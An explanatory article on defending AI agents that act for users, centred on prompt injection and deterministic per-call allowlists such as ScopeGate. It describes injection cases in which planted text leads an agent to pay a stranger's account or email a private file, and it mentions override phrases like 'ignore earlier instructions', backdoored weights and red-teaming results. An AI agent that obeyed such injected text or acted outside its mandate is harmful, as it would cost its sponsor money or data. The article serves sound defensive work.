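# Runtime guardrails and action allowlists for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

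## What is an agent's mandate, and how can injected text lead the agent outside it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes another, until the task ends. People use agents to answer email, book travel, pay bills and run code. These tasks require access to real accounts and machines, so an agent works with authority that belongs to its sponsor, the person or organisation it acts for.

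Runtime guardrails are checks that operate while the agent runs and can block, change or hold its inputs, outputs or actions. An allowlist is a guardrail that lists the actions, argument values or destinations the agent may use, and the system refuses the rest. Developers put such checks outside the model because text from a stranger, in an email or on a web page, can change what the model does next.

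An agent acts through tool calls. A tool is a function that the program makes available to the model, such as one that sends money. A tool call is a structured request to run that function with particular arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The model writes the request, and the program around it runs the function. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes this process as a loop. In each turn, the model receives a context, which contains the user's request and every earlier call and result, and returns a set *C* of proposed calls. A controller outside the model can check these calls. It passes a subset *E* of them to the tools, and the results join the context for the next turn. The loop stops when *C* is empty. In an agent with no check on its actions, *E* equals *C*, and every well-formed proposal runs.

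### Ability, mandate and proposal

An agent's credentials determine what it can do. A bank login, for example, may cover every transfer the account holder could make. The mandate is what the sponsor has authorised for a given task, and it is usually much narrower, such as one payment to one payee. The proposal is the call the model has just written, which may fall outside the mandate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, argue that agents commonly merge two decisions that security systems keep separate: choosing an action and establishing the authority for it. The agent already holds credentials when it chooses, and these often stay valid for a whole session, so it can carry out its choice without a separate check on its authority.

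A call can fall outside the mandate without breaking any technical rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a use of information as unauthorised when it goes against the desire of the person who controls the information, and "possibly" against the constraints of the system too.

A tool call outside an agent's mandate can look almost the same as one inside it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a bill file. The agent has to open the file to find the recipient's account, but it also comes across a message from someone else telling it to use a different account. Whether it follows the bill or the message, the agent calls the same payment tool with the same amount, and only the account differs. Its bank credentials allow either payment, but its mandate covers only the payment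 to the biller.

The user never typed an account number, though. They named the file to take it from, so this mandate is partly a reference to a source. The user authorized only the number in the bill, not the one in the message, although the model may have received both as tool output.

Li and colleagues call this a within-tool attack. A cross-tool attack is easier to spot because the choice of tools reveals it, whereas in the payment case only the recipient does. In their cross-tool example, the user wants a summary of a conversation on Slack, a workplace chat service, and a malicious message in the conversation tells the agent to find a private file on a cloud drive and email it to an outsider. Summarizing the conversation requires neither opening the drive nor sending an email.

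Mandates also include steps that nobody spelled out. A user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a certain file has presumably authorised it to search the drive for that file.

### One text for instructions and data

The message in the payment example is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone plants in content the agent will read and that change what the agent does. The attacker controls part of a tool's result, which is added to the context the model uses to write its next proposals. The attacker does not change the user's request or the program. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that the attacker also does not have to get past an authorisation check, because the injection redirects an agent that already has the authority.

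*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this works, starting from the older problem of SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into an input such as a web form, a badly written application pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the input separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. This separation is possible because a database handles commands and stored values differently.

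There is no such difference in a language model. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the emails and the web pages all arrive as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the model predicts the next token from the sequence so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the whole CV as data, but the model may still act on the hidden line.

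Developers can make injection harder by training a model to put its user's instructions first or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that developers can't solve this problem once and move on. These are informed judgements about present models rather than proofs.

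Users sometimes want an agent to follow outside instructions, so a model that recognised every such instruction would still have to decide which ones to follow. Li and colleagues describe a login in which a website emails the user a one-time code and tells the visitor to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored all outside instructions could not finish logging in. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user asked for, so the agent cannot decide from the instruction's wording alone.

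### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

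Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It went wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. It then ran with authority from both its user and that permission, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. When Tymshare patched the rules, new permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen boolean operators. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output in a file gives the compiler a capability for that file, which the user can do only if they already hold one.

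An agent that pays the stranger's account is a confused deputy. The stranger has no access to the user's bank and supplies only a value, which the agent acts on with its own authority. David C considers agents worse than classical confused deputies, which engineers can repair, because a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit the system's actions without using a model.

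Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper are goals for such safeguards. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority," as quoted in the online guide *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*.

Least privilege limits the damage in the payment example. An agent that pays one bill needs no access to the cloud drive and no right to transfer more than 100 dollars. But least privilege can't protect the 100 dollars itself, because the job requires a payment. Protecting that sum takes complete mediation, which here means checking the payment and its recipient after the model proposes the payment and before the tool executes it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, stresses that every use of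 authority must be checked. A developer who only chooses the agent's tools in advance has let it make payments without deciding who may receive them.

### Manipulated, compromised and mistaken agents

The agent in the payment example is a manipulated agent. Nobody has altered its model, code or tools, and hostile text steers it. In a compromised agent someone has altered one of those parts, or the sponsor has no good reason to trust them. Mellafe Zuvic describes two routes through the model itself. A downloaded model file may run hidden code when a developer loads it, which safer file formats and scanning partly address. Or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may contain a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase brings out an action the attacker chose beforehand. How to detect backdoors of that sort is an open research problem. (Usage varies: both Mellafe Zuvic and Kabbinamakki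 Suresh and Gao also write "compromised" where injected text has merely steered the model.)

A check on tool calls can stop a harmful call regardless of its cause. For example, a rule that allows transfers only to the right account blocks a transfer to the wrong one, whether the model is backdoored or following injected text. But Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who cannot change the framework, the tools or the policy. If someone has altered the payment tool, a call with the correct recipient will pass a check that examines only the call, but the money can still go elsewhere. Such a check also doesn't control what the agent tells its user in ordinary text.

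An agent can leave its mandate without an attacker's involvement. An agent asked to pay a supplier's bill might misread 100 as 1,000. It might also find another supplier's overdue bill in the same folder and pay it correctly, even though the user never asked it to. An injection filter would catch neither mistake because there is no injected text, but a rule on recipient and amount would stop both payments. Prompt injection tests reveal little about such failures because they measure whether an attacker's goal is achieved.

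### Injections on the public web

Most evidence about injection comes from experiments, but researchers have begun to search the web for live examples. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches, since tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, which means roughly one URL in 124,000 had a confirmed injection.

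Few of these injections resemble the payment example. Site operators had placed about four in five of them on their own sites. Another 2,124 came from third-party material such as job postings, and only 220 from visitors' comments and posts. In a slightly larger collection that also includes finds from two internet-scanning services, about 4,000 of 15,387 injections were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors as bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most widespread template is a request for the model to produce random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

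Khodayari and colleagues also gave such pages to 13 models to summarise, in 5,200 trials. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The trials measured only whether models obeyed while summarising, so they do not directly estimate how often an agent with a payment tool would lose money.

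Google's threat-intelligence teams similarly searched several Common Crawl snapshots and described the results on the company's security blog in April 2026. They matched phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the hits and checked the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This widely cited figure is hard to interpret because Google gives no counts, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. Much of what the teams found was pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

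Both studies probably undercount injected text. They searched for known phrases, which an attacker can easily avoid. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private email, where a false payment instruction is more likely to appear.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

A sponsor can infer little from the rarity of injections on the web about how an agent will respond to a well-made one. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the attacker's action as a step that the user's task required. The twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%, with wide variation within both groups. The figures count attempts because the test environment blocked any real effect.

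The more usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the attacker achieves the goal. With a guardrail in place, this can be much lower than the rate of attempts, because a blocked payment counts as an attempt but not a success. Researchers pair the attack success rate with utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, because a guardrail that refused every call would stop all attacks but be useless. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports tests in which one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

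Many studies of guardrails take both measures on the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments: banking, travel booking, Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive. Each environment has user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals). In banking, for example, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and puts the attacker's text where outsiders' text would naturally occur, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the environment to see whether, for instance, money has moved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

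According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks on their own, as if the user had asked for them. This gives a baseline for what the agent is able to do, since a weak model may fail at the attacker's task out of incompetence. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of a training defence, notes that the user's task and the attacker's can both succeed in the same run. For example, an agent can book the right hotel and also leak a security code.

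The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.2, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use, also has 97 user tasks but has 949 pairs. *SecOPD* reports the same total for version 1.2.1, with 560 pairs for the workspace, 144 for banking, 140 for travel and 105 for Slack. Workspace pairs therefore make up 59% of the weight in an overall attack success rate, and banking pairs make up 15%. Most of the tasks are also simple. *AgentDyn* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark with longer tasks, puts the AgentDojo average at three steps, about what it takes to open a bill, read it and pay it.

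## Why is it not enough to instruct the agent or screen what it reads?

A developer can try to keep an agent within its mandate by writing rules into the prompt, or by screening emails, web pages and other tool results for injections before the model receives them. Both guardrails are meant to make the model propose the right calls, but neither checks those calls at the tool boundary, the point between the model's proposal and the tool's execution. If the model still proposes a wrong payment, the payment goes through.

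### Rules written into the prompt

Most agents have a system prompt, which is text from the developer that the model receives before the user's request and that describes the agent's job and its limits. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an elaborate version. It puts the user's request and every tool result between labelled tags that mark where outside text begins and ends. It then adds rules, for instance that everything inside the tags is untrusted and that the model should not normally follow instructions from tools. Developers can add rules for their own application, such as one that forbids an email assistant from sending or changing emails. In the paper's example, an assistant preparing a weekly report finds an email with an injected instruction to forward messages to a stranger, and leaves that email out of the report.

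Nothing outside the model enforces a rule of this kind, so it works only if the model gives it more weight than the text that contradicts it. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that some models may misinterpret the rules or follow them only partly, and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them. They offer other controls alongside the rules, including a permission list that ordinary code enforces. They claim that the written rules significantly reduce successful attacks but leave benchmarking that protection to later work.

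Some prompt rules can be replaced directly by controls outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In one of their cases, an agent's prompt limits what it may show each user, but someone can talk the agent into showing more. Rittenhouse and Johnson would instead restrict the database query to records the user is already allowed to open, so the other records never reach the model.

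### A permission list in the prompt, and the same list in a proxy

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well models keep to a list of permitted tools. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for real services, such as the payment company Stripe, and labelled each by domain, such as payments, analytics or messaging. The tools followed the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call tools. Each agent had a role in one domain, and each of 200 tasks pushed it towards a tool in another. In one task, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

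A quarter of the 200 tasks named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, as in the refund example, and a quarter put an innocent step before the forbidden one. Uppala ran every task on three models under three conditions. In the first, the model received between 71 and 182 tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools with a system prompt that listed every permitted tool and prohibited all others, however the task was framed. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The proxy also checked each call before passing it on, in case the model called a tool not on its list.

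The table gives the share of tasks in which the model selected a forbidden tool. The test did not measure whether these attempts led to harm.

| Model | No guidance | Permission list in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The list in the prompt made a large difference to Llama and Haiku and a modest one to Qwen. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen selected a forbidden tool 52% of the time without the list and 58% with it. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which selected a forbidden tool 96% of the time without the list and 22% with it. Each figure comes from 50 tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

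The 0% follows from the design. A model cannot select a tool missing from its list, and the proxy refuses the call if the model invents the name. This would hold for any model if the proxy works and has correct information. Uppala assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool registry or the credentials that state the agent's role. If someone labelled a payment tool as an analytics tool, the proxy would offer it to the analytics agent. The proxy checks only which tool the agent calls, so it would not stop a bill-paying agent from paying the stranger's account.

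The figures for the prompt need more caution. Uppala tried only one prompt template, and a better one might lower them. His main test also forced the model to call a tool, so it could not refuse or ask a question. He ran a separate test without that constraint, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The requests were different, but this suggests that Haiku's 11.5% overstates how often it would break the rules if it could decline. Uppala concludes that compliance has no reliable relationship to a model's general capability, but three models are weak evidence for this. Because he placed the hostile wording in the user's own request, the test measures how models treat rules under pressure, not indirect prompt injection.

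That separate test also included 140 legitimate requests. The proxy denied no permitted call, but the models' success rates still changed. Llama's rose from 77.9% with the prompt list to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes such changes to the different set of tools each model had to choose from.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a much larger test, a month-long competition in which expert attackers tried to make agents running on 22 models violate their deployment policies. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and attacks in it succeeded against all the tested agents and policies at rates near 100%. The low average in the competition is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would fare against an attacker who already has a good attack.

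### Detectors that screen incoming text

A detector examines text before the agent's model acts on it. The simplest detectors look for known phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of these, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase an instruction. Other detectors are classifiers, models trained on examples of injections and of ordinary text. A classifier scores each new text, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The developer decides what an alarm does, such as removing the text or stopping the agent.

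Detectors miss some injections and raise false alarms on harmless text. Lowering the detection threshold catches more injections but also interrupts more legitimate work. False alarms can easily outnumber real injections because most text is harmless. Khodayari and colleagues' search of the public web confirmed an injection at roughly one URL in 124,000. If a detector caught every one of these but also flagged 1% of the other pages, an agent reading pages at random would get about 1,240 false alarms for each real injection. The ratio would be lower in the inbox of someone attackers have targeted. A user who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore the detector's warnings.

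In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo, including three detectors: DataSentinel, Meta's LlamaPromptGuard2, and a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa, which checks every tool result and aborts the agent if it finds an injection. They judged all three ineffective, with high rates of both misses and false alarms. They think the detectors may work well on text similar to their training data but fail to generalise to AgentDojo. Progent is a competing defence that checks tool calls, so its developers had an interest in the comparison. Still, AgentDojo's injections are public and fairly simple, and a detector that fails on them is unlikely to do well against a determined attacker.

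Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small detector may not understand an injection that the agent's larger model can understand and follow. A detector as capable as the agent's model would narrow that gap but would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares detectors to web application firewalls, which filter known attacks on websites and are useful as a safety net for applications that their owners cannot properly secure.

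A larger detector would not necessarily solve the problem, because the user may want the agent to follow an outside instruction, as with the emailed login code. A false message saying that a supplier has changed its bank account contains no instruction, but it can divert a payment just as well as an injected order can. A detector that examines each text separately cannot determine which account the user meant to pay.

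Protection around the model can nevertheless help. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts, up to 100 per environment. Without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0%. The company's older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. The rates for three other Claude models fell from between 12.0% and 13.8% to about 2% with the improved set. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how much legitimate browsing the safeguards interrupted.

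More generally, defences that pass fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### Training the model to resist injection

Developers can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to refuse planted instructions. SecAlign, a method that Neelou and colleagues summarise, does this with a mixture of injected and ordinary prompts. The training adds no delay when the agent runs, but it requires expensive computing, and developers have to repeat it as attacks change. A company that builds its agent on somebody else's model usually depends on the supplier to do it.

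Shi and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo without any added defence. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 6.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.8% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap does not show how much this training helped. But a developer who chose either of the more resistant models would have faced far fewer successful attacks before adding any guardrail.

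Newer models do better still. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic says that injection resistance improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of an indirect injection benchmark, in which a single attempt succeeded in 0.2% of cases against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another company) and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these comparisons about its own product, although the benchmark comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan.

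An attacker can usually try again, so a low success rate per attempt can still become a high one overall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a single-attempt success rate of 4.7% for that older model on a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100 when *p* is 4.7%. Attempts are evidently not independent, and some situations withstand many attempts while others fail early.

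An attacker can also send one message to many people. At a 0.2% success rate, a message that reached 10,000 similar agents would succeed about 20 times on average.

Resistance also varies with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model's best published figure applies to an agent with different tools.

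### Can anyone eliminate injection?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition organised by Gray Swan. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but much more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, but not the reverse.

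The competition took place before Opus 5 appeared, so it does not show how that model would have done. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That result is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers choose the attacks most likely to work, so their success rate could be higher. OpenAI conceded in December, according to the same article, that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

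Government advice is close to that position. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls injection a residual risk that no product can remove, and he warns buyers about any vendor that claims to stop it. He thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. NIST describes injection as an ongoing challenge and wants security tests to keep changing as attackers do, but it does not say whether injection can be eliminated. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language model applications. That ranking reflects the risk's importance and does not address whether anyone can eliminate it.

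*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It says that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and it recommends injection filters and a clear order of priority among instructions in the prompt. But it also recommends setting constraints that the agent cannot override, using an approved list of tools, and confining agents to low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

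### Proposing an action and executing it

The probability that an agent carries out an unauthorised action is the probability that the model proposes it multiplied by the probability that the system executes it once proposed. Prompt rules, detectors and training lower the first probability. The second is close to one unless the system checks tool calls before running them. Such a check can reduce it to zero for any call that its rules forbid. When Shi and colleagues added their own check on tool calls, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B.

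Security practitioners increasingly recommend this division of labour. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the most critical design pattern for agent security is default deny at the tool boundary, which means the system refuses any call that no rule permits. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every call against the user's authorisation, even though the model's resistance to direct injection had improved. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at Concentric AI, applies the same reasoning to what an agent may read. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, he says that controls on the model's behaviour never reduce bad outcomes to zero, but an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read.

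Dropping the other layers for that reason would be a mistake. An agent that keeps proposing forbidden calls may never finish its user's task, even if the system blocks them all. A resistant model also forces an attacker to make more attempts, and David C notes that failed tool calls can alert a monitoring team while the attacker is still refining the attack. Most importantly, a check can refuse only what its rules exclude, so the model's resistance to injection is the sponsor's only protection against an attack that stays within those rules.

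## How does an allowlist decide whether a tool call may run?

A check at the tool boundary can refuse a payment regardless of what the model has read. The check is usually ordinary code and is deterministic, so the same call and the same rules always produce the same decision. For example, if the check compares two account numbers, the wording of an email can't change the result.

Engineers often divide the allowlist check into two parts. The policy enforcement point sits between the model and the tool and holds each call while the policy decision point compares it with the policy and returns a decision. The enforcement point then forwards or refuses the call. It has to be the only route to the tool, because it cannot refuse a call that goes another way.

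### One payment at the tool boundary

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has read the 100-dollar bill and proposes a call to its payment tool, with a recipient's account and an amount. A check could handle the call like this:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the call and reads the tool's name and arguments. It refuses a call that it cannot parse.
2. It looks up the tool in the list for this agent, and refuses the call if the tool isn't there.
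3. It tests each argument. The recipient must have the form of an account number and must also be one of the accounts that the sponsor has verified. The amount must be a positive number.
4. It tests the limits. The amount may not exceed a ceiling, and the payment may not repeat one that the agent has already made.
5. If the call passes every test, the enforcement point forwards exactly the call it checked. Otherwise the bank receives nothing, and the model gets an error message as the tool's result.

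After a refusal the agent's loop continues, so the model can correct the call, give up the payment or tell the user what happened.

Many agents have only parts of this check. The table compares a list of tool names, a type check (whether each argument has the right form) and a check on the arguments' values. The agent in the table may use only the payment tool and a tool for reading files.

| Proposed call | List of tool names | Type check | Check on values |
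|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the biller 100 dollars | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Pay the stranger's account 100 dollars | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Pay the biller 1,000 dollars | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Pay the biller 100 dollars a second time | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Pay the biller an amount written in words | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Email the bill to an outsider | refuses | accepts | refuses |

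The stranger's account passes the first two checks because it is a real account number in a call to a permitted tool. The third check rejects it because the set of verified recipients contains only the biller's account. The code doesn't need to determine whether the message in the file was an injection. But somebody must have verified the biller's account beforehand, or the check needs a way to trace the number back to the bill the user named.

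The set of verified recipients is an allowlist that works by default deny, so it blocks payments to any other account. If a developer instead blocked only a list of forbidden accounts, an attacker could get past it by opening a new account. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle they called "fail-safe defaults".

Omissions from an allowlist are also likely to be noticed sooner than omissions from a blocklist. If a developer leaves a fraudulent account off a blocklist, the agent can send it money and perhaps nobody notices for weeks. Under default deny, the agent can't pay a legitimate supplier the developer forgot, but the user soon finds out. Default deny therefore blocks some legitimate work, most of all in tasks that involve people or companies the user has never dealt with.

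### Choosing the tools and authorizing the call

The list of tool names is a form of capability gating, which controls which tools an agent has. Uppala's proxy also did this by hiding payment tools from an analytics agent. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may run with the values it contains.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) reports an audit of three widely used pieces of software, looking for a step that authorizes each call from the model, with its actual argument values, before the tool runs. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. The Stripe Agent Toolkit gives an agent tools for working with the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read their public source code at fixed versions so that others can inspect the same lines.

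All three had capability gating by default, but none had a default check on argument values that was deterministic and refused whatever it could not approve. Mellafe Zuvic sent an unauthorized payout to a simulated payment service through LangChain's normal route from model to tool, and the payout ran. A companion test did the same for LlamaIndex.

This finding concerns defaults, and developers can add their own checks to all of this software. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as candidates for hardening and does not claim to have found security vulnerabilities. The audit did not cover the internal workings of Stripe's remote tool server. Defaults still matter because a developer who believes the framework has already authorized a call has no reason to add a check.

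The current documentation suggests the defaults have changed little. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* lists ready-made components that developers can add to an agent's loop, including a pause for human approval, a cap on the number of tool calls, and an "Auto mode" in which a model blocks calls it classifies as risky. None of the listed components checks a payment's recipient against a list of authorized recipients.

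Developers using LangChain's Deep Agents package can restrict one kind of argument, file paths, by writing rules for which paths an agent may read or change. LangChain applies these rules only to the package's built-in file tools, not to custom tools or tools connected through MCP, so they would not protect a payment tool. It also allows any operation that matches no rule.

Stripe controls access mainly through credentials. It recommends giving its agent toolkit a restricted key, whose permissions determine which tools are available. A business that connects an agent through Stripe's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can set different permissions for different accounts. Withholding refund permission reliably prevents an agent from issuing refunds, but when a key allows refunds, the agent's program can't determine from the key which refund the user wanted.

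Other suppliers let developers add a check but leave them to write the rules. OpenAI has optional "tool guardrails" that run before or after a function call and can inspect its arguments. According to Microsoft, MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Microsoft has released an open-source toolkit that adds one.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check of the missing kind, called ScopeGate. It has five stages:

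- **Scope.** The tool must be among those the agent may use.
- **Authorization.** The argument values must be authorized. In the payment test, the verified set held a single merchant account.
- **Money.** The amount must not exceed a ceiling.
- **Idempotency.** The call must carry a key that identifies the payment, so that the system can recognise a repeat. An agent may repeat a call without any attacker, for example because the first response got lost.
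- **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses whatever the earlier stages have not positively approved.

The authorization stage blocked the unauthorized payout that had run under LangChain's default. It would also block a payment to the stranger's account in the bill example, even for the correct 100 dollars. The protection against repeat payments is less certain if the model writes the key itself, because a manipulated agent could attach a new key to an old payment. It would be safer to base the key on the bill number in the sponsor's records.

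Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed bypass attempts, and ScopeGate refused all of them. The attempts included altered values, values of the wrong type, variants of tool names, odd amounts and missing idempotency keys. In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker and adapted its attempts over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls that GLM-5.2 produced and allowed the two harmless ones. The other nine rounds produced malformed output.

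Another test used a more realistic attack, in which the injected message looked like a routine update from a finance department. Two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, each attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate blocked all twenty attempts. In a separate control test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

The results are good, but the sample is small. Ten correct decisions on legitimate calls are compatible with a false refusal rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level, and a company that pays hundreds of suppliers would want a much more precise estimate. Counting refused attacks is less informative here than it is for a detector, because an account outside the verified set always fails the comparison if the code is correct. The attack tests therefore mainly check whether the code is correct.

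An early version of ScopeGate allowed a payment if its amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. The program refused a payment only when the amount was greater than the ceiling, and every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. The published version refuses NaN at the money stage, and its test script checks that it does.

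A developer can avoid that error by reversing the test, so that the program runs a payment only when the amount is *at most* the ceiling. NaN fails this test, so the payment stops. This is default deny applied to a single comparison, because the program refuses any call not shown to be acceptable.

ScopeGate has one independent author, Mellafe Zuvic, who also conducted the audit and wrote the fixed attacks. The code is public, and anyone can rerun the main demonstration with one command, but Mellafe Zuvic lists testing by outsiders as future work and says the zero results apply only to the attacks and number of rounds tried.

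ScopeGate decides from the call and the policy alone, whatever caused the call, so the case for its design doesn't depend on those numbers. In its security guidance, AWS similarly asks for a deterministic check before a tool executes, however the agent arrived at the call.

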